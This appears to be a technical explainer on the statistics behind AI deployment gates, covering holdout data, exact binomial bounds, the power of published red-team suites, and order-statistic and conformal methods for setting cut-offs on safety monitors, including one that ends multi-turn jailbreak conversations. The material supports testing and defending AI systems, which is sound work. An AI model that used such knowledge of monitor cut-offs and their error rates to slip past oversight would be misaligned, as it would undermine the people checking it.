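# Holdout data and the statistical validity of thresholds for AI deployment decisions

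## Deployment thresholds and the statistical claims behind them

A deployment threshold is a maximum or minimum, set by policy, for some measured property of an AI system, which a developer or regulator uses to decide whether to release the system, hold it back or pause it. A gate is the rule that turns the measurement into that decision. The measurement comes from a test of a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but the decision concerns every case the system will meet in use. Statistical theory can extend a result from the tested cases to the rest with a stated risk of error, usually on the assumption that the test data were not used to build, choose or tune the system, or to design the test. A holdout is test data kept out of all that work until the final test.

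A developer might require its language model to refuse requests for working malicious software, and count any answer that gives the requested help as a failure. The developer releases the model only if a test shows with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. The 1% threshold is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. The 95% confidence level limits the chance that a model above that threshold passes the test. The developer has to choose both numbers, because no experiment can determine them.

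Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators separate the choice of threshold from the test. An authority would publish the acceptable failure probability in advance. A tester would then compute an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, and the system would receive a certificate only if that limit was no higher than the published figure. They base the proposal on aviation, where a safety-critical function may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. That figure came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment.

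Gates used in practice can be less formal. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for applications built on language models. It requires a safety pass rate of at least 95%, rolls a release back if the rate is below 66.5%, and leaves results in between for manual review. The thresholds are based on scores from the developers' own trial use and balance quality against speed of release. The gate compares the pass rate observed in the test with these thresholds.

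### Three uses of data at a gate

The gate in the example compares a result with a threshold. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI built a gate of this kind in *READY or Not* (2026) and tried it on AI agents that audit hospital records. Their threshold is a reliability target for the agent and its human reviewers together, such as getting 76% of audits right.

The same study also uses a cut-off, a number computed from data that a deployed system compares with a score. Engineers often call both this number and the deployment threshold a "threshold", so the two are easy to confuse. In the study, each agent gives a confidence with its verdict, and the system accepts verdicts at or above the cut-off and sends the others to a clinician. Two agents that got 72.8% and 72.5% of audits right on their own needed clinicians to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to qualify at the same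 76% threshold.

In the running example, the developer might place a classifier in front of the model to score each request for signs of malicious intent and block those that score above a cut-off. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) computes the cut-off for this sort of monitor from a separate calibration set, so that the risk stays below a target level.

Developers also use test data to decide whether an update should replace the current version of a running system. This practice has become pressing with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI agent proposes changes to its own prompts, tools or code and a gate accepts or rejects each one. The obvious rule is to keep any change that scores higher on the test. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran that rule on three benchmarks with two language models. On average, 45.59%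 of the updates it accepted were actually no better than the version they replaced.

### From the sample to the population

The population in the running example is every request for malicious software that users might send. It also includes the chance variation in the model's answers, since a language model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. The true failure rate, p, is the share of failures over this population. Nobody can observe p, so the developer counts the failures in a sample of, say, 100 requests.

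*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider set. A release decision needs the generalized figure because users will make requests beyond the developer's 100.

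At that sample size, the observed failure rate is a poor guide to the true rate, p. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the threshold, has about a 13% chance of producing no failures in 100 independently drawn requests, and a rule based only on the observed rate would then release it. An upper confidence bound, U, accounts for this chance variation. It is computed from the sample by a method that has at most a stated probability, here 5%, of putting U below p. The developer releases the model if U is below 1%. Chatrath and colleagues use the equivalent lower bound on reliability, so an observed score above the target is not enough to qualify a system.

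A gate can err in two ways. A false pass approves a system whose true failure rate is above the threshold, and a needless stop holds back a system whose true failure rate is below it. The 5% in the example limits only false passes, which a gate could prevent by never releasing anything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) notes that such a rule satisfies the safety guarantee but has no deployment value.

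Needless stops are common near the threshold. A model with a true failure rate of 0.9% should pass, but a test of a few hundred requests will stop it more than nine times in ten. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes the validity of a safety certificate, which means that the bound on error holds, from its availability, which means that a finite amount of data can produce a pass at all. A developer whose model is needlessly stopped has a legitimate reason to try again, and much of the trouble with holdouts starts with these retries.

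### What a finite-sample guarantee promises

The guarantee is that, before anyone draws the data, the procedure has at most the stated probability of erring, whatever the value of p. If p is above 1%, the gate releases the model only when U is below 1%, and therefore below p. By construction, U falls below p in at most 5% of samples, so the gate releases such a model at most 5% of the time.

"Finite-sample" means that the limit holds at the sample size actually used. Many textbook formulas are approximations that become accurate only as the sample grows. The usual formula for the upper limit on a proportion takes the observed rate f and adds a margin proportional to √(f(1 − f)/n), where n is the number of items. With no failures in 100 requests, the margin is zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0% on the failure rate, which is absurd. An exact bound, calculated from the binomial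 distribution (the distribution of the number of failures in n independent trials), is about 3%.

The share of bad systems among those released depends on what developers submit, and the guarantee for a single test does not limit that share. If a developer submits only models with a true failure rate of 2%, few will pass, but every one that does will be a false pass. A pass therefore does not mean that the model is safe with 95% probability, though people often read it that way.

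Research on updates has had to address this directly, since one system may go through hundreds of decisions. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − α, that every update accepted during the entire run is a real improvement. The user chooses the error level α. Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of unacceptable updates among those accepted. This more lenient criterion allows an occasional bad update, on the reasoning that a gate designed to block every bad update would also reject many useful ones.

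Guarantees for cut-offs often specify two limits. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' evaluations of pilot answers to select a rule for releasing AI answers. There, α limits the error rate among the released answers, and δ limits the probability, over the draw of the calibration data, of selecting a rule that breaks the α limit. The running example has the same form, with α at 1% and δ at 5%. Some guarantees are weaker and hold only on average over calibration draws, so an unlucky draw can produce a cut-off that lets through too much. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* contrasts these with guarantees that hold for all but a δ share of draws. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious cut-off and typically more data, which is worthwhile where a single safety violation would have serious consequences.

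### The conditions

A statistical claim about a threshold assumes that the test items come from the population of interest. A sample of requests for malicious software written in tidy English supports claims only about requests written that way. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which small changes of syntax that preserved meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%, which is far larger than a 1% threshold. Their certificate therefore covers only a declared range of inputs.

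**The test items need to be suitably independent.** Thirty requests, each paraphrased ten ways, make 300 test items but carry much less information than 300 separate requests, because a model that fails on one wording of a request tends to fail on the others. Chatrath and colleagues require the unit of sampling to match the unit of the claim. They do not count repeated runs of the same case as new cases, and when cases cluster, for example by patient or customer, they compute the bound in a way that preserves the clustering.

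**The developer must fix the model, the scoring rule and the threshold without knowledge of the items.** The word "holdout" refers to this condition. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that standard methods of inference assume a fixed procedure that the analyst selected before examining the data. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the evaluation set is independent of the initial system, the development data and any randomness in the process that proposes changes. The two-line argument for the gate needs this condition because it treats p as a fixed number and lets only the sample vary. Once the sample has influenced the model, p depends on the sample too, and the 5% figure no longer follows.

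The condition is awkward to check because it depends on how the test items were handled in the past, and a table of test scores doesn't show whether someone looked at them last month.

### Training, development, calibration and holdout data

Developers try to meet the third condition by dividing their data according to what each part may influence.

| Data | Permitted use | In the running example |
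|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fitting the model's parameters | Harmful requests paired with the refusals the model should learn |
| Development set | Tuning, comparing and debugging, as often as the team likes | Requests on which engineers try out instructions and compare versions |
| Calibration set | Computing a cut-off | Requests that fix the score at which the classifier blocks |
| Holdout | The final test | Requests that nobody runs until the release candidate is frozen |

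Names for these datasets vary, and they matter less than which choices the data could affect. Many engineers call the development set a validation set. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use the same term and reserve "testing data" for an independent evaluation before the system reaches the market. Gao and colleagues call the data behind their gate's decisions a "validation pool".

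Sun and colleagues divided their data this way in an experiment where a language model proposed changes, over 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. The program learned from 50,000 examples, and the language model received feedback from another 20,000. The gate accepted or rejected changes using a set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, which stayed the same in every round. To find out whether the accepted changes were real improvements, the researchers needed another 50,000 examples that had not been used in any of these steps, because the gate's data had already informed 200 rounds of decisions.

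A cut-off is part of the system being tested, so the developer has to compute it before the final test and on different data. Chatrath and colleagues choose theirs on a development set and freeze it before looking at the held-out cases. If the system fails, they report either that it is not qualified or that the evidence is insufficient, and any change made after someone has seen the results requires new held-out cases. Some institutions also withhold the test data from developers entirely. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on blind data inside a sequestered environment.

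Holdouts seldom lose their independence through cheating. Ordinary work does it, by three routes.

Tuning is the most familiar case. After the model misses the deployment threshold, an engineer reads the requests it got wrong, adds a sentence to the system prompt to cover them, and runs the same test again.

Early stopping can look like good practice. A team scores each night's saved copy of the model on the holdout and ends training at the copy with the lowest failure rate.

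Changing the test design alters the measurement but not the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a good-practice guide from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that evaluators may need to refine the scoring rubric for open-ended answers after seeing early outputs. It recommends that they record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

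## What an unused test set can prove

If the developer in the running example has kept its holdout untouched and the other conditions above hold, it needs at least 299 requests to pass the gate, and the model must not fail on any of them.

### The zero-failure rule

A model with true failure rate p has probability 1 − p of handling one randomly drawn request without failing, and probability (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent requests without failing. At p = 1% and n = 299, this probability is 4.95%, and it is lower for any worse model. A developer that releases a model only after 299 clean results therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing a model that fails on 1% or more of requests. With 298 requests, that chance can be as high as 5.004%.

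In general, n clean items support the claim that the failure rate is below p, with error probability δ, when (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p). For small p and δ = 5%, n must be at least about 3/p. Equivalently, n clean items put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement.

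A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly failures were detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thorough the detection methods were when a study reports a count of zero. For a language model, the detection method is the grader, which is often another model. If the grader misses a fifth of real failures, a model at the 1% threshold appears to fail 0.8% of the time, and its chance of completing 299 requests with no recorded failures rises from 5% to 9%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate the grader's errors and adjusts the test for the uncertainty in that estimate.

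### Allowing some failures

With one or more failures, the developer can use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets it out, the upper bound U after k failures in n items is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

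Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n items fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. With k = 1, it has two terms. For a model at the threshold and 473 requests, the chance of no failures is 0.86% and the chance of exactly one is 4.12%, for a total of 4.98%. A test that allows one failure therefore needs at least 473 requests.

In every row of the table below, the risk of a false pass is at most 5%, but good models fail more often in some rows than in others.

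| Failures allowed | Items needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The minimum test of 299 items is therefore a poor choice for most developers. It stops a model with half the permitted failure rate almost four times in five, and a model with a tenth of the permitted rate about a quarter of the time. At a fixed test size, reducing needless stops increases false passes, so only more data can reduce one without increasing the other. Requiring higher confidence makes needless stops more common unless the developer also allows some failures and tests more items. For example, a zero-failure gate at 99% confidence needs 459 items without a failure, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%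 passes it only 10% of the time.

The developer has to pick a row before the test starts. Switching from the first row to the second after seeing one failure gives a bad model a second chance to pass, which the 5% does not account for.

### Bounds that are too loose or too tight

Hoeffding's inequality gives another finite-sample bound, which applies to any independent scores between 0 and 1, including graded ones such as "partly harmful". The chance that the observed average falls short of the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives U = f + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where f is the observed failure rate.

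That generality makes the Hoeffding bound loose when failures are rare. After 299 clean requests the bound is 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% takes 14,979 clean requests, about fifty times as many as the exact calculation requires. The inequality has to hold for scores as variable as a fair coin toss, which has a variance of 0.25, while pass-or-fail results with a 1% failure rate have a variance of only 0.0099. A developer with pass-or-fail results has no reason to use the Hoeffding bound instead of the exact calculation.

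When failures are rare, the normal approximation sets the upper limit on a model's failure rate too low. The textbook formula is useless after a test with no failures, and it still misleads after a test with one. One failure in 265 requests gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.997%, so the model passes a 1% threshold. But a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 26% chance of producing at most one failure in 265 requests, which is five times the nominal 5% error rate. The exact upper limit is about 1.8%. The formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, while counts of rare failures are skewed. It also estimates the spread from the observed failure rate, so a lucky sample makes the model look better and the measurement look more precise.

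Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so it understates the shortfall near 1%. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide.

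That advice is sensible for estimating an average score. But a gate needs its error limit to hold at one particular failure rate, the threshold, and a method that performs well on average may not ensure that. The one-sided Wilson bound falls below 1% after 268 clean requests, when the risk of a false pass is 6.8%. The flat-prior bound does much better because it equals the exact bound with one extra clean item added, so it needs 298 requests instead of 299. Thulin excludes the one-sided Wilson bound from the comparison because it performs so poorly, and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals.

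### Who carries the burden of proof

The gate in the running example requires the developer to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. A different gate would release the model unless the test produced significant evidence that the rate was above 1%. Both gates can be described as having a 5% error rate, but they give very different protection.

Suppose the developer tests the model on 100 requests. Under the second rule, it takes four failures to stop the model. Three are not enough, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce three or more about 8% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 2% passes 86% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 65% of the time. Under the first rule, no model can pass, because 100 results without a failure only bring the upper bound down to about 3%.

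A smaller test makes the second rule even easier to satisfy. With 20 requests, a model that fails 5% of the time has a 74% chance of passing. This rule gives a developer a reason to test less, whereas under the first rule a small test only lowers the developer's own chance of passing.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar case for experiments on how much an AI system helps people carry out harmful tasks. Behavioural scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, but in these experiments missing a real danger is more serious. The paper therefore recommends enough participants to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant effect, it recommends an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". For this test, researchers state in advance the largest effect they would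 accept, and then have to show that the true effect lies within that margin.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance a numerical margin for how far apart the two models could score and still count as equivalent. Singh's experiment shows that a small gap in scores can be weak evidence of equivalence. Two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 maths problems, yet their results differed on 17.66% of the problems. At that rate, even if the two were truly equal, a test would need 2,730 problems for an 80% chance of showing that they were within 2 points of each other.

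### How large are existing safety tests?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published suites, most of them collections of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that may gain from doubts about existing tests, but the formulas are standard and anyone can check them.

The main calculation estimates statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. It compares a hypothetical model that has a 1% harm rate with an improved one that has a 0.5% rate, each tested on every prompt in a suite. The power to detect the improvement ranges from 14.9% for the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, reaches 22.6%. For 80% power, each model would need about 3,679 prompts.

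The usual sample-size formula for comparing two rates is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ = 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and z₂ = 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 1% and 0.5% it gives 3,679 as well. Solved for power, it gives 16% for the smallest suite and 59% for the largest, close to the results Kaur got by simulation.

Kaur calculates the percentages using assumed harm rates, and the only fact about each suite that enters the calculation is its size. The calculation does not account for the fact that the 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that measure whether a model refuses too much, or that SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The analysis therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect and does not rank the suites' quality.

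Low power in this comparison also doesn't make a suite useless at a gate. Comparing two models is harder than comparing one model with a fixed threshold, because chance affects both scores. Kaur points out that seven of the eight suites have the 299 items that a clean pass at 1% requires. But if the test allows some failures, only the largest suite has the 1,941 items needed to give a model at half the threshold an 82% chance of passing (see the table above).

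### Very rare harms

The number of clean items required is inversely proportional to the threshold. A threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995, 0.01% requires 29,956, and 0.001% requires 299,572. At the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, the same rule would require about three billion hours without a failure.

A perfect score that looks reassuring when the harm rate of concern is 1% can therefore be almost no evidence against a lower rate. A model that produces harm once in a thousand requests has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence from a perfect score by how much more likely that score would be if the model were twice as safe. Here it would be only about 1.3 times as likely. If developers can test at most 100,000 independent prompts, then for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a perfect score is always less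 than twice as likely from the safer model. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

That limit comes from the assumed budget and from comparing one rate with half that rate. A run of 100,000 prompts without a failure still supports an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and some testers can run far more than that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports bounds of about 5 in a million for models that never failed on certain templated problems, where a program fills in the names and numbers. A bound that low requires about 565,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence. Many of the failures that did occur clustered at a few values of particular numbers, while the names made little difference. Testers could find such failures sooner by sampling those values more heavily, as long as they reweight the results to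 match the population. Dangerous biological or chemical requests are much harder to generate and grade in such quantities.

Better probing can provide more evidence of safety than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are invented, and a real tester would have to measure the first on a model known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as a single trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on earlier replies.

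### Related items and repeated runs

Paraphrased requests raise the same counting problem. Thirty requests in ten wordings each make 300 items, but they don't count as 300 independent items under the zero-failure rule if results for the same request are correlated. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 items carry about as much information as 158 independent ones.

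Kaur warns against putting this effective size into the exact bound, because the correction applies to the variance of an average, not to the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate and those rates vary around p. With the same correlation of 0.1, a system at the 1% threshold has a 12% chance of completing all 300 items with no failures. The chance rises to 41% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 74% if the ten paraphrases of a request always succeed or fail together, the same as for 30 separate requests.

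Developers seldom know the correlation, but they can avoid relying on it by drawing 299 independent groups and counting a group as failed if any item in it fails. If the groups are equal in size, the share of groups that fail is at least the average failure rate across items, so 299 groups with no failures rule out a 1% failure rate whatever the correlation.

The effect can be substantial on large benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the uncertainty for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On the reading test DROP, allowing for grouping made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. However, the correction doesn't help after a clean test, because it estimates correlation from differences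 between scores, and a clean test has none. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave intervals that were too narrow on small grouped tests.

Repeated runs of one prompt form a group too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran fixed prompts many times and found an average failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A single run shows only whether the prompt passed or failed that time, and even after ten runs without a failure, the prompt's true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

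For the gate, though, one run on each of 299 independent requests is enough. The true failure rate averages over both requests and the chance variation in answers, and a single run per request samples both. Extra runs on the same requests reduce only the uncertainty from variation in answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run per question cuts the variance of the average by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Extra runs are more useful for finding failures to fix. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using them on prompts that haven't failed yet but seem most likely to. That suits a development set, but the raw failure rate on prompts chosen this way does not estimate the rate in the population.

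Reports of test results often leave unclear what was counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 held-out prompts. Testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the harmful cases were counted by prompt. The figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers. The share of answers that are harmful is closer to what users would experience, but it cannot be calculated from these figures.

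NIST's guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation (AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses this sort of ambiguity by recommending that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model, state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. It also shows how to use generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability, and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, illustrates the difference with two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on any one question but their accuracy varied less between questions, so repeated runs would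 be more useful.

These models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require further assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check against the data. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks of general ability, where right and wrong answers were both plentiful. A holdout safety test with no failures has no variation from which to estimate either component, so the developer still has to count independent requests.

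## Setting a cut-off from calibration data

In the running example, a classifier screens requests before they reach the model and blocks those that score at or above a cut-off. Suppose the developer wants it to miss at most 5% of harmful requests. This limit can be looser than the gate's 1% because the model will refuse many of the harmful requests that get through. A very low cut-off would meet the limit but block nearly every request, so the developer wants the highest cut-off that the calibration data can justify.

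### Order statistics

A cut-off chosen to miss 5% of the harmful requests in the calibration set is about as likely to miss more than 5% in the population as to miss less. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) chose cut-offs that just met an error limit on each of 1,000 simulated data sets, and about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate above that limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

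Neyman–Pearson classification puts a firm limit on the more serious kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. In the running example the serious error is a missed harmful request, and the other is a blocked harmless one. The method that Tong and colleagues propose then has four steps:

1. Train the classifier and freeze it.
2. Score n harmful requests that played no part in the training.
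3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off, where k is the largest number that keeps v(k) at or below δ.

The quantity v(k) limits the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α. For a classifier that blocks high scores, it is

v(k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Statisticians call the k-th value in a sorted sample an order statistic. To see why the formula works, let q be the score below which 5% of all harmful requests fall. We don't know q, but any cut-off at or below it keeps the miss rate within the limit. The lowest calibration score is above q only if all n scores are. Each score has a 95% chance of being above q, so the chance that all of them are is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 requests and 4.8% for 59.

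The developer therefore needs at least 59 harmful requests for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, and with exactly 59 has to use the lowest score as the cut-off. This is the zero-failure rule with a limit of 5% instead of 1%. With 93 requests, the developer can use the second-lowest score and block fewer harmless users. Raising the limit to 10% reduces the minimum to 29 requests, while lowering the confidence level to 90% reduces it only to 45.

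The method requires independent draws from the population of harmful requests, but it doesn't require a good classifier. A poor classifier gives some harmful requests very low scores, which lowers the cut-off and blocks many harmless requests. The procedure is still in use, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays.

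A developer can choose the same cut-off without the statistical reasoning and then claim too much for it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its cut-offs at the lowest score among 100 known harmful texts, which guarantees no misses on those 100. If the texts were a fresh random sample, the order-statistic calculation would also support a claim about new texts, but only that the classifier misses less than about 3% of them.

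### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the same frozen classifier and the same separate set of harmful requests. The developer ranks the calibration scores from highest to lowest and sets the cut-off at the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 59 requests and a 5% limit, the cut-off is the 57th-highest score, which is the third-lowest.

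A counting argument justifies this cut-off. If the 59 calibration requests and the next harmful request are exchangeable, the new request is equally likely to land in any of the 60 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if it lands in the bottom three, which has a 5% chance of happening. Nineteen calibration requests are enough for this method, because the next harmful request then has a 5% chance of ranking lowest of the 20.

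Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (*Conf-Guard*, 2026) use the rule to stop jailbreaks that attempt to talk a model out of its safety training over several messages. Their system scores a conversation after each turn and ends it when the score crosses the cut-off. They treat whole conversations as exchangeable, but not the turns within one, because attackers adapt as they go. A developer could meet this condition by picking attackers at random from a fixed pool and asking each to do their best. The guarantee then applies to attackers from that pool.

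They also calibrate on malicious conversations only. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a system that never blocks anything is correct on 99% of it, so a 95% guarantee over all traffic would be worthless. Calibrating on attacks alone bounds the share of attacks that succeed.

The same rule can limit false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used it to control how often a phishing filter flags legitimate emails. With scores from the model Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, while the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The scores took only 10 or 11 different values, which left few possible cut-offs. A developer who asks a language model for a harm score is likely to have the same problem. The conformal guarantee still holds when scores are tied, but ties can force a more cautious cut-off than the limit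 requires.

### Average guarantees and guarantees for the cut-off in hand

With the same 59 requests, the order-statistic method sets the cut-off at the lowest score and split conformal prediction sets it at the third-lowest. The conformal limit of 5% holds only on average over calibration sets, while the order-statistic limit holds for at least 95% of them.

| Harmful requests | Order-statistic cut-off | Chance that it misses more than 5% | Conformal cut-off | Chance that it misses more than 5% |
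|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | None available | – | Lowest score | 38% |
| 59 | Lowest score | 4.8% | 3rd lowest | 43% |
| 500 | 17th lowest | 3.4% | 25th lowest | 47% |

More data makes violations of the limit smaller but not less likely, because the conformal method uses the extra data to bring the average miss rate closer to 5%. For continuous scores, the true miss rate of a cut-off at the k-th lowest score follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) links this result to work on tolerance regions from the 1940s. With 500 requests, the miss rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point and is below 6.7% for 95% of calibration sets. A cruder bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits to Vovk, gives 10.5%.

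*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a simulation that used conformal methods to set stock levels in a supply chain with three service targets. The average over 100 runs met every target, but 48%, 44% and 45% of individual runs fell short of the three targets, respectively.

An average guarantee suits an organisation that sets many cut-offs, for example one for each of several hundred customers, and cares about the total number of misses. A developer who sets one cut-off and uses it for months can't average over many, and under this guarantee that single cut-off has nearly an even chance of breaking the limit. The order-statistic method suits that developer better, although it blocks more harmless requests because its cut-off is stricter. With 59 calibration requests, its average miss rate is 1.7%, well below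 the 5% allowed.

### Conformal risk control

Some misses matter more than others, so the developer might assign a loss of 1 to letting through a request for a complete working virus and 0.2 to letting through a request for a fragment of one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal method to losses of this kind.

For each possible cut-off, the developer computes L̄, the average loss on the n calibration requests, and then chooses the highest cut-off for which

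n/(n + 1) × L̄ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, explain the second term as an allowance for the next case, which might incur the worst loss. With 500 requests and a limit of 5%, the average calibration loss must be no more than 4.81%.

The procedure guarantees that the expected loss on the next harmful request is at most α. The version of the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes the expectation over both the calibration data and the new case, so this too is an average guarantee. If every miss has a loss of 1, the procedure picks the same cut-off as split conformal prediction. If a complete miss has a loss of 1 and a partial miss has a loss of 0.2, a 5% limit permits one complete miss in 20 harmful requests or one partial miss in four,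 so the developer's choice of weights matters as much as the choice of limit.

The method also needs a loss that never increases as the cut-off becomes stricter. Blocking more requests can't add a miss, so the developer's loss qualifies. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives the remaining conditions: the trained model stays fixed, and the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable given the model's training data.

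### Learn then Test

Other quantities can rise or fall as the cut-off becomes stricter. One is the share of harmful requests among those the system allows, since a stricter cut-off blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles such cases by treating each candidate cut-off as a hypothesis to test.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, apply it to this share. Their procedure needs a frozen classifier, a calibration set containing harmful and harmless inputs, a limit α, an error level δ and a list of candidate cut-offs. The developer must fix the list and its order without looking at the calibration set, normally putting the strictest cut-off first. For each candidate in order, the procedure counts the N inputs it would allow and the K harmful ones among them. It then uses the binomial sum behind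 the Clopper–Pearson bound to compute p, the chance of seeing K or fewer harmful inputs among the N if the true share were α. If p is at most δ, the procedure certifies the candidate and moves to the next. It stops at the first failure and returns the certified cut-off that allows the most inputs. If the first candidate fails, it certifies nothing and the system blocks everything. With α and δ both at 5%, a cut-off that allows 59 calibration inputs passes only if none of them is harmful.

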